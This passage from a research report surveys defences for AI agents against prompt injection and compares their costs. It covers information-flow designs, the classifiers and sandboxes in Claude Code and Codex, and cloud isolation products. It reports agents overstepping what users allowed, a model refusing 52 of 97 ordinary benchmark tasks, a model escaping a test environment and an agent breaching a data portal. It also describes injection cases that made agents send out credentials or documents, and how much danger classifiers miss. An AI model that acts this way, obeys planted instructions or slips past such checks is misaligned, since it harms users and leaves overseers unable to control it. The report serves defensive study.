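The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, along with attacks hidden in the data. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack. The abilities it lost are harder to read from the headline result, which is that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent. That basic agent was under the same kind of policy checks. The averages across the four settings, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, were:

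| Agent | Benign utility |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 84% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% |

Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The policies lowered it by 42 percentage points, and hiding data recovered 8 of them. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the advantage of the agent that hides data over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16 points.

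### What a blocked task means

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like this one are unfair to the safer designs. The tests of CaMeL and FIDES counted a task as failed if it needed an action that the policy didn't allow, while the undefended agent could take any action, as if a person had approved it. In real use, many products ask the user before an agent sends a message or runs a command.

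One proposed measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. An agent that works alone has k = 0, and the usual score for an undefended agent corresponds to unlimited k. A second measure is the total number of approvals on completed tasks. Even a basic form of labelling cut this total on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because only actions that the labels couldn't clear needed approval.

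The Prudentia design tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. Compared with FIDES, it raised task completion without approvals by up to 9% and cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to approve a source instead of an action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten actions. The user then has to judge whether the whole email is safe, which may be harder than judging one action.

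Several of these researchers also built FIDES, so they have an interest in a measure that favours it. The argument is still sound for products that would otherwise ask users to approve every important action. It is weaker for users who turn approvals off, because they have no approval requests for a safer design to remove.

### Permissions in ToolFence and workers in AgentSys

Two later designs keep more of the ordinary agent loop, in which the model reads a result and decides what to do next.

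*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) relies on permissions for particular actions. A separate model reads only the user's request and approved tool descriptions, then writes a list of permissions. For the budget task, one permission might allow the agent to send a single email, with the budget file attached, to an address found in the latest email. The agent then works normally and reads the email itself. Before each action, ordinary software checks the tool, the details and the number of uses against the permissions. If no permission matches, another model judges whether the user's request requires the action and can grant a new permission.

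In one set of tests, removing ToolFence's check on details such as recipients raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 5% to 24%. Removing its ability to grant new permissions instead lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44% to 36%. ToolFence also saves time by using a model only for the exceptions. It needed 0.9 model judgements per task, compared with 2.8 when a model judged every action.

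This design has a gap that CaMeL's policy on readers would cover. If the attacker can write in the email the user named, the wrong address also comes from the permitted source, so a check on origin alone can't distinguish it from the right one. The designers report a related failure, in which the attacker's account number appeared in the user's own request.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of separate memory for each program. The main agent never receives the full result of a tool call. Instead, it starts a temporary worker and specifies in advance which fields to return, such as "address: text". The worker reads the full result, such as an email, returns those fields and shuts down.

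Throwing away the full tool results limits how long a planted instruction can affect the agent. In an ordinary agent, every result stays in the model's input, so the model processes the instruction again at each step. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 61% of the time when planted in the first result and 6% when planted in the third. Throwing away the full results also keeps the main agent's input short, which may help it focus on the task.

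Workers may call further tools, but another model has to approve any call that could change something. If that model rejects a call, AgentSys tries to remove instructions from the text and restarts the extraction. The main agent's calls don't go through this check, so in the budget task, a worker that returned the attacker's address could cause the main agent to send the file there. A text field can also carry an instruction back to the main agent, though it gives an attacker less room than a complete email.

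### The measured costs

The table compares the main results. All but the last two rows come from AgentDojo. Tokens and time are multiples of what the undefended agent used.

| Design | Tested by | Benign utility, undefended → defended | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its developers | 84% → 77% | 2.8× input, median task | – |
| CaMeL | Li, Cao and Xiao, on Qwen3-max | 66% → 43% | – | 12.95× |
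| ToolFence | Li, Cao and Xiao, on Qwen3-max | 66% → 64% | – | 1.63× |
| CaMeL | Wen and colleagues, on GPT-4o-mini | 64% → 30% | 7.4× | – |
| AgentSys | Wen and colleagues, on GPT-4o-mini | 64% → 64% | 4.0× | – |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues, on GPT-4o | 84% → 50% | – | – |
| CaMeL for computer use | Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* | 42% of tasks the undefended agent had solved | 1.88× | – |
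| FIDES for computer use | Foerster and colleagues | 33% of the same tasks | 29.6× | – |

In 200 AgentDojo runs, the undefended agent took an average of 6.3 seconds, ToolFence 10.3 and CaMeL 81.7. Most of the added delay comes from extra model calls. The token counts from the ToolFence tests exclude tokens used by the defence's own models, so they understate its total token use.

Some defences add less overhead because they leave the agent's structure alone. PromptArmor, which uses a model to clean suspicious text, took 1.51 times as long as running with no defence and let through only 0.8% of attacks on AgentDojo. But 60% of attacks succeeded against it on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. The structural defences also did worse there, with 29% of attacks succeeding against ToolFence and 35% against CaMeL. At the other extreme, IsolateGPT keeps applications in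 separate compartments. It stopped every attack in tests by Wen and colleagues but completed only 6% of ordinary tasks.

### Why the figures disagree

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL kept 92% of the undefended agent's benign utility in its developers' tests, 65% in the ToolFence study and 47% in the AgentSys study. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an ordinary agent, but the AgentSys result does not support that description.

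Part of the difference comes from the models. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a correct program for data it can't see, which is hard for a small model such as GPT-4o-mini. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 on the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the program needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result.

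CaMeL's results also depend on how the test is set up. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't explain the format of the tools' results. An ordinary agent can see the format for itself, but CaMeL's privileged model needs this information to write its program, so both CaMeL's developers and Peters-Gill and colleagues added it. A test without it would make CaMeL look worse. Some studies also ran CaMeL without policies, which avoids blocked actions but removes its protection against wrong addresses.

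Researchers also tend to test their own design against its rivals. The ToolFence and AgentSys teams both found that CaMeL was secure but impractical, and that their own designs barely reduced performance on ordinary tasks. They may be right, but each team knew how to get the best from its own software and had less reason to tune a competitor's. The results more favourable to CaMeL aren't independent either, because Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

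Even a model's score without a defense can be misleading. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks. None of the attacks in that version succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so a customer using GPT-5.5 would have seen CaMeL's drawbacks and no benefit on this benchmark. That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is safe, because attackers who adapted their methods were able to defeat every leading model tested in a large public competition.

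### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL is much harder to apply to an agent that operates ordinary programs by clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every action, but a CaMeL plan has to exist before the agent has seen anything. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice covers the page. At each branch, a quarantined model checks the screen to determine which case applies. A typical plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

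They report that this retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. On a single attempt, the agent completed 28% of the tasks that the undefended agent had solved. Five attempts are useful only if someone can identify the successful one and the failed ones did no harm. An agent that books a flight, for example, can't simply try five times.

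Security was also less complete than on AgentDojo. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it can do little to restrict a click at a point on the screen without information about what is there. Fake notices in advertisements could lead the agent to choose a harmful branch of its own plan, and the extra checks the researchers tried didn't reliably prevent this. One check, a second opinion from other models, raised token use from 1.88 times that of the undefended agent to 6.57 times.

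### One result as a tax

Leike measures a performance tax as extra computing power. AgentSys suits the measure best, because it completed about as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. It used 3.25 million tokens for the benchmark, and the undefended agent used 0.82 million. If tokens are a fair stand-in for computing power:

**tax = 3.25 ÷ 0.82 − 1 = 2.96, or about 300%**

CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens in the same study, 640% more than the undefended agent, but completed fewer than half as many tasks. Its tax can't be calculated here, because nobody has shown that any amount of extra computing would make up the difference. Some of the tasks it failed require the agent to act on text that CaMeL doesn't let the planner read, so repeating them wouldn't help.

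A tax of 300% is far above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. But it applies only to the model's bill, and people's time may cost more. Suppose a task uses 5 cents' worth of tokens and a defence triples that, adding 10 cents. An approval that takes 15 seconds of a person's time at $40 an hour costs about 17 cents. With these invented prices, a defence that removes one approval per task saves more than it costs.

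### Is this the path from Mach to L4?

L4 passed messages much faster than Mach without weakening the boundary between programs. ToolFence's improvement over CaMeL looks similar, with a delay 1.63 times the undefended agent's, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. Part of the improvement also has a similar cause. L4's designers concentrated on making the usual message fast, and ToolFence handles the common case with a short check in ordinary software, using a model's slower judgement only for exceptions.

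But the later agent designs also gave up some of what CaMeL guaranteed. In ToolFence, the model that plans actions reads untrusted text, and another model can add permissions during the task. AgentSys relies on a model to approve its workers' calls. That model doesn't see the original emails, but it sees the details of each proposed call, which may include text an attacker wrote. In this respect, the savings are more like the speed Huawei gained by merging services on phones, which weakened a boundary.

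AgentSys let through only 0.78% of attacks on AgentDojo, so the results hardly show the difference. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.78% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9922¹⁰⁰, or about 54%. When Wen and colleagues used a program that kept rewriting the attack after each failure, the success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking tasks. Repeated attempts don't weaken a design that rules out an action altogether, provided its software and policies are correct. But other researchers found flaws in CaMeL's software, which can lose track of some indirect influences on a value.

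A closer parallel to L4 would reduce the overhead without moving the boundary. Prudentia partly did this by reducing approvals without changing how FIDES enforces its policies. In the computer-use tests, the CaMeL and FIDES versions both kept the planner from seeing the screen, but the CaMeL version used about a sixteenth as many tokens, mainly because it called the planning model once rather than at every step. Stronger models have also reduced the number of tasks that agents fail because of CaMeL. L4's designers could calculate the minimum time a message would take on a given processor, but nobody has a comparable figure for how many tasks an agent must fail when its planner can't read the data.

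## Which protections agent vendors and users have adopted

Agent vendors have mostly chosen protections that interfere less with ordinary tasks than CaMeL or FIDES. Two of the best-known coding agents now offer both a sandbox around the commands the agent runs and a second model that approves or blocks risky actions. How much these protections help depends on whether they are on by default and whether users leave them on.

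### Claude Code: from prompts to a sandbox

At first, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files freely but had to ask for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic relied on its users, who were developers, to tell harmless commands from destructive ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

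Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox the company added that October, which uses isolation features of macOS and Linux. A command, and any program it starts, can change files only in the project's folder and reach only approved websites. The sandbox needs both limits. With open network access, a planted instruction could make the agent send out the user's keys, and with access to every file, the agent could escape the sandbox by changing certain files.

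In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the boundary. Isolation slowed microkernels, but here it saved time because the alternative was a person reading every command.

However, users had to turn the sandbox on themselves. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, they also have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

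### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic's next step, auto mode, lets a model give most of the approvals that the user used to give. It works as follows:

1. The agent can read and search files without any review.
2. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later.
3. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow the action. It first gives a quick yes or no. If the quick answer is to block, it reasons about the case at length before deciding.
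4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. This design borrows a little from CaMeL, in that the model that judges an action doesn't read most of the untrusted text, though the model that plans the action still does.

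Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the classifier's tokens, so it now bears that part of the cost of safety. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through a cloud provider still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week, but the change for Enterprise customers had apparently not happened yet.

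### The evidence for the new default

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the longer plans that Claude presented for approval. The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most commands are probably safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

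An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers provides better evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

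The testers' own code and data were not at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. The experiment probably understates how well people review commands on their own machines. But the gap is too large for a modest correction to reverse, and the decline during a session fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic had seen among real users.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious, unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have used each for different work.

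The productivity figure is weaker still. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but doesn't explain how it calculated this. Early adopters may already have been the heaviest users, and more pull requests don't show that the code is better or more useful.

### A judgement is not a boundary

The share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses depends on the test:

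| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | – | 7% |

The overeager actions in the first row are attempts to help that went beyond what the user had allowed. Because there were only 52 cases, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

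Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would then interrupt more work. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With the slower check added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones.

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks forbidden actions regardless of how a model classifies them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a classifier had nothing suspicious to detect because the instruction came from the user, but that blocking network traffic would have kept the credentials from being sent.

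Enforced boundaries can have gaps too. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher found that a hidden instruction in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents there with the attacker's key. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was permitted, and the documents ended up in the attacker's account. Anthropic responded by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credential.

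Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Codex starts with the sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, network access is off and the operating system typically limits the agent to the current project. The agent has to ask before it goes beyond these limits. The user answers these requests by default, but can choose to have them answered by Auto-review, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI released in April 2026. The user can also select "full access", which turns off both the sandbox and the requests.

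OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". If the reviewer approves an action, the sandbox still confines the agent's other actions. In an illustration Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After those rejections, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask a person three times. Auto-review therefore reduced the requests a person would have faced from 720 to three, a factor of 240. OpenAI's general estimate is a factor of about 200.

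A mistake by the Codex reviewer can affect only the small share of actions that leave the sandbox. When Claude Code's optional sandbox is off, the classifier checks almost every shell command, and no operating-system boundary limits a command that it wrongly allows.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from a company called Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 attacks hidden in material that the agent would read, ten times each:

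| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no safeguards | With the automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 5.8% |

Auto-review, together with the sandbox, stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex. Auto mode could hardly improve Claude's result, because its models already resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The difference between the two products' results therefore comes mostly from the models. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

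OpenAI's rules for its own staff are stricter than the options it gives customers. OpenAI requires employees to run Codex inside the sandbox and doesn't give Codex open-ended internet access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces its limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

### Why Cowork moved its agent out of the virtual machine

The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its users are mostly office workers, and Anthropic didn't expect them to judge shell commands. The virtual machine could access only the folders that the user had chosen, and passwords stayed outside it. One advantage was that no component outside the machine could grant the agent an exception.

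Anthropic first ran Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the program that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out extensions installed on the user's computer, partly because some needed to communicate with other local programs, such as databases.

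Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is plausible for the agent itself, but an extension outside the virtual machine has the same access as any other program the user installs. Anthropic gave up part of the boundary to make the product reliable and keep existing extensions working, and similar reasons limited isolation in Windows and Chrome. Speed had little to do with Anthropic's decision.

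### Sandboxes for rent

Cloud companies sell isolation to businesses that build their own agents. These businesses usually package programs in containers, which share the host machine's kernel. Sharing a kernel is a serious risk if an agent continually writes and runs new code.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has released two products that give such code its own kernel. In June, AWS (2026) introduced Lambda MicroVMs, small virtual machines that can each serve one user or job for up to eight hours. Nitro Sandboxes followed on 9 November, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). AWS says they give each container the isolation of a virtual machine at close to full speed. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) lists agents that run generated code among the intended uses and reports that AWS charges nothing extra.

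Customers turn on Nitro Sandboxes for each workload by changing one line of configuration. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that the sandboxes can't use graphics processors directly, and that customers get only half the computing power on machines where each processor core runs two threads at once. AWS doesn't charge extra for the sandboxes, but those customers could still have to pay for twice as many machines.

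Microsoft and Google have similar products. The trade publication The Stack reports that Microsoft's Azure can put groups of containers in small virtual machines, and that Google has an Agent Sandbox for running agents and the code they write. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, customers can choose between virtual machines and gVisor, a layer that handles most system calls before they reach the real kernel. Customers have to select either one in their settings.

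All these products isolate each customer's agent from the host and from other customers, but they don't stop the agent from misusing a mailbox that the customer has connected to it.

Buyers also have trouble comparing sandboxes. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) covers the products that one security engineer already knew about, and it takes more than an hour to read. Willison (2026) complains that such products are "rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. This is Akerlof's problem of hidden quality. Willison praised Anthropic for publishing a detailed account of its own methods.

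### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run continuously and take instructions through messaging apps, became popular in early 2026. Unless the owner sets up a sandbox, its tools can generally do whatever the owner's account can do on the host computer. Many people evidently wanted a capable assistant enough to accept that level of access.

Larger companies later added protections around OpenClaw and similar agents. By March 2026, AWS offered a ready-made OpenClaw installation on a rented server, which at least keeps the agent off the owner's computer. OpenAI runs its persistent agents with the Codex sandbox, Auto-review, a separate identity for each agent and detailed monitoring. Ordinary users are unlikely to set up all of these protections themselves.

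### What 30 products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of agents on the market. The researchers looked in public documents for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used, general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these.

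| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries without information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools, including Claude Code | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business automation platforms | 13 | 66% |

Nine of the 30 products, mainly coding tools and browser agents, had a documented sandbox or virtual machine. Another nine had no documented protection against harmful actions. Documentation for seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandbox. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

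A product may have protections that its documentation doesn't mention. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and only four companies sent substantive corrections. Some products may also be safer than their entries suggest. HubSpot's agents, for example, work mainly within the customer's own business records, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere. But buyers have to rely on much the same public information, so the gaps are a problem even if the products are safe.

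Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is more worrying. It carries out tasks without stopping for approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of a sandbox. In 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could take control of it by hiding instructions in web pages.

### What users switch off

| Protection | On by default? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | Not at launch | 84% fewer prompts inside Anthropic |
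| Claude Code auto mode | Yes on most paid plans since August 2026; opt-in for Enterprise | Standard inside Anthropic |
| Codex sandbox | Yes | 93% of actions in OpenAI's illustration |
| Codex Auto-review | No | Most Codex desktop use inside OpenAI, measured in tokens |
| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | No | – |

All the use reported here is by employees of the companies that make the products, who are hardly typical customers. The best figures on ordinary users come from Anthropic's data for June 2026, before auto mode became the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. Almost half of command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points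 every five weeks.

CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), a separate survey of 203 people who use coding agents, found a similar pattern. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without looking closely. The figure is self-reported, so it may be too low.

Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the people who set them are better protected than before. But people who had deliberately chosen to run without checks kept that setting unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch.

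### Rules about where data may go

In both Claude Code and Codex, unlike in CaMeL, the model that chooses the next action reads untrusted files and web pages. Some products have adopted a simpler safeguard. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS that checks what an agent has already done before allowing another action. A rule could, for example, block internet access after the agent opens a confidential file. This resembles the labels in FIDES, but a record of past actions is less detailed than a label on each piece of data. Claude Code's classifier also checks whether a destination is public or private before letting the agent send code there, but it relies on judgement, so it may make mistakes that an enforced label would prevent.

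### What moves adoption

Productivity is the best-supported explanation for which protections were adopted. Users removed protections that interrupted them, and Anthropic and OpenAI responded with designs that interrupt less. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because repeated approval prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off the checks. These less interruptive designs are alignment windfalls, since customers benefit from them immediately, even if no attack comes. Separating trusted from untrusted text has no such immediate benefit for someone who has already turned the prompts off.

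Incidents and reported flaws have led to specific repairs. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* reports that Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs. The company then paused some tests, strengthened its test systems and imposed new conditions on outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. This is good evidence that incidents change how companies test their models, but it concerns test environments, not the products customers use.

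The most serious known incident outside a laboratory, an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, has had a less visible effect on products. The publication Information Age reported that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. By then OpenAI had released Auto-review and Anthropic had changed its default, so public reaction to the breach can't explain either decision.

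Business buyers also influence vendors, though not always towards more isolation. Companies considering Cowork asked why their security software couldn't see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which falls short of live monitoring. But Amazon offers regulated industries a way to run Claude in their own data centres and keep agents inside their own cloud accounts (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026), presumably because it expects enough of them to pay for this.

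Compliance certificates are the clearest evidence of what buyers demand. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 25 had documented compliance with at least one standard, such as a security audit, while only nine had a documented sandbox. Vendors of business platforms describe safety mainly as compliance and data security. A vendor can meet these requirements without confining its agent, much as computer makers in the 1980s could earn a C2 security rating by adding features to their existing systems.

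Insurance and proposed laws have the least evidence behind them as reasons companies adopt protections. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that runs agents without a sandbox, and a law could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. Either would make the company choosing the protection bear more of the loss. But in explaining its new default, Anthropic mentions only safety, fewer interruptions and higher output. Government agencies from several countries, including Australia, the United States and Britain, have published guidance on adopting agents, but companies are free to ignore it.

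## Where the comparison with operating systems holds and where it fails

Researchers who compare agents with operating systems disagree about what the language model corresponds to. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user, the agent platform as the kernel and tool calls as system calls. Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor and the software around it as the operating system. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) also starts by comparing the model to a processor, but warns that a resemblance does not amount to a theory.

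Whether we compare the model to a user or a processor matters because engineers design operating systems to survive users who make mistakes or get tricked. If the model is like a user, a platform may be able to survive the same failures in the model. But every kernel has to trust the processor to execute instructions exactly and enforce the boundary between programs, and a model does neither. Lin and colleagues therefore divide the system into a probabilistic part, in which the model generates text, and a deterministic part, in which ordinary software decides what the model may do.

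### Sandboxes are fast and models are slow

The boundary crossings that slowed early microkernels matter much less to an agent, because its steps take seconds. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a light Linux sandbox and compares its start-up time with those of other systems. *Airlock* (2026), which describes another system for confining agents, reports an average of 85.7 seconds and about ten model steps per task without confinement. The table combines these figures, assuming that the agent starts a new sandbox at every step.

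| Sandbox | One start | Ten starts | Added to an 85.7-second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 0.06 s | 0.07% |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | 0.3 s | 0.4% |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 1 s | 1.2% |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 2 s | 2.3% |
| Docker containers | 300 ms | 3 s | 3.5% |

The figures come from different machines, so the percentages are rough. Starting a sandbox can still take far longer than running the command inside it. *AgentLens* (2026) measured a median of 2.9 ms for a text search, about a hundredth of Docker's start-up time. But the model takes around six seconds per step, so a user would hardly notice either delay.

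Confinement also slows the commands themselves. Airlock increased the time spent on local work by 33%, but the whole task took only 7% longer, because local work was less than a fifth of the total time.

*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports less favourable results. Starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total time in its tests, and the model took only 40 to 45%. But engineers can do much of this startup work in advance. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes preparing the sandbox the model will most likely need while the model is still writing its request, and *Readie* (2026) copies sandboxes from snapshots with the necessary software already installed. At the design-software company Figma, keeping sandboxes ready cut the wait for one by 90%, according to QCon AI's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026). Memory is not much of an obstacle either. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence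 in LLMs* (2026) reports that 512 sandboxes used 5% of one large server's memory.

Separating trusted from untrusted text can limit which tasks an agent can complete, and a faster sandbox can't remove that limit. CaMeL, for example, fails some tasks because its planner can't read untrusted text.

A single sandbox can't replace that separation either. Wang and Zheng point out that one legitimate step often needs private data, outside communication and untrusted text together, and that combination is enough for an attack. Sandlock can divide a task into stages, so that the stage reading a web page has no network access and the stage with network access can't read the page. The operating system enforces this division with little overhead, but someone still has to design the stages, and some tasks can't be split this way.

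### Drivers and proofs written by AI

According to the catch-up argument, a newcomer needs more work than an established system for each unit of progress and so keeps falling behind. AI now does much of that work. If it multiplies every engineer's output by a, the earlier formula becomes:

**gap = G + a × (M − K/c) × t**

When a is the same for both sides, a team that was falling behind falls behind faster. In the earlier example, with 100 engineers on each side, a lead of 300 units and c = 1.5, the gap after five years was 467 units. If AI tripled both teams' output, the gap would be 800 units. The newcomer benefits only if AI helps it more than the established team. If AI tripled the newcomer's output but raised the established team's by 50%, the newcomer would catch up in six years.

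There is some reason to expect such a difference. A newcomer largely copies existing behaviour, so its developers can run an old program on both systems and compare the results. AI does well when it has such a test. But AI also helps the established system's developers keep changing it.

*Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Linux driver code changes to keep up with the rest of the kernel, and how well AI models can make those updates. Linux now has about 15,100 driver files, eight times as many as in a 2006 study, and a typical release changes about 11,400 lines of driver code for this reason alone. The researchers tested AI models on 316 driver updates that Linux developers had already made. When the old driver no longer compiled, the model DeepSeek Flash matched the developers' version in 41% of cases. When the old driver still compiled, it matched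 in only 3.3%, often because it failed to detect that a change was needed.

The strict comparison understates the model's success, because a different patch can also be correct. Counting the alternatives the researchers accepted on review raises the two figures to about 69% and 9%. But 27 of the 103 patches they reviewed introduced new bugs, even though all 103 compiled. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did no better on the strict comparison, though GPT-6.1 Sol ran at a low reasoning setting.

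AI has had more success with proofs, where a checker rejects every invalid step. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including code for encrypted connections. The checker confirmed 49,280 claims, and supervising the work cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. However, Philipp proved full correctness only for selected routines. For the rest, the proofs ruled out errors such as reading beyond the end of a list, and the checker missed some defects that other tests or human reviewers found.

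seL4 needs harder proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), general-purpose models failed to prove a sample seL4 theorem even after several rounds of error messages. The researchers responded by training a model for the task and adding software to repair its steps. That work dates from March, and newer models may need less help.

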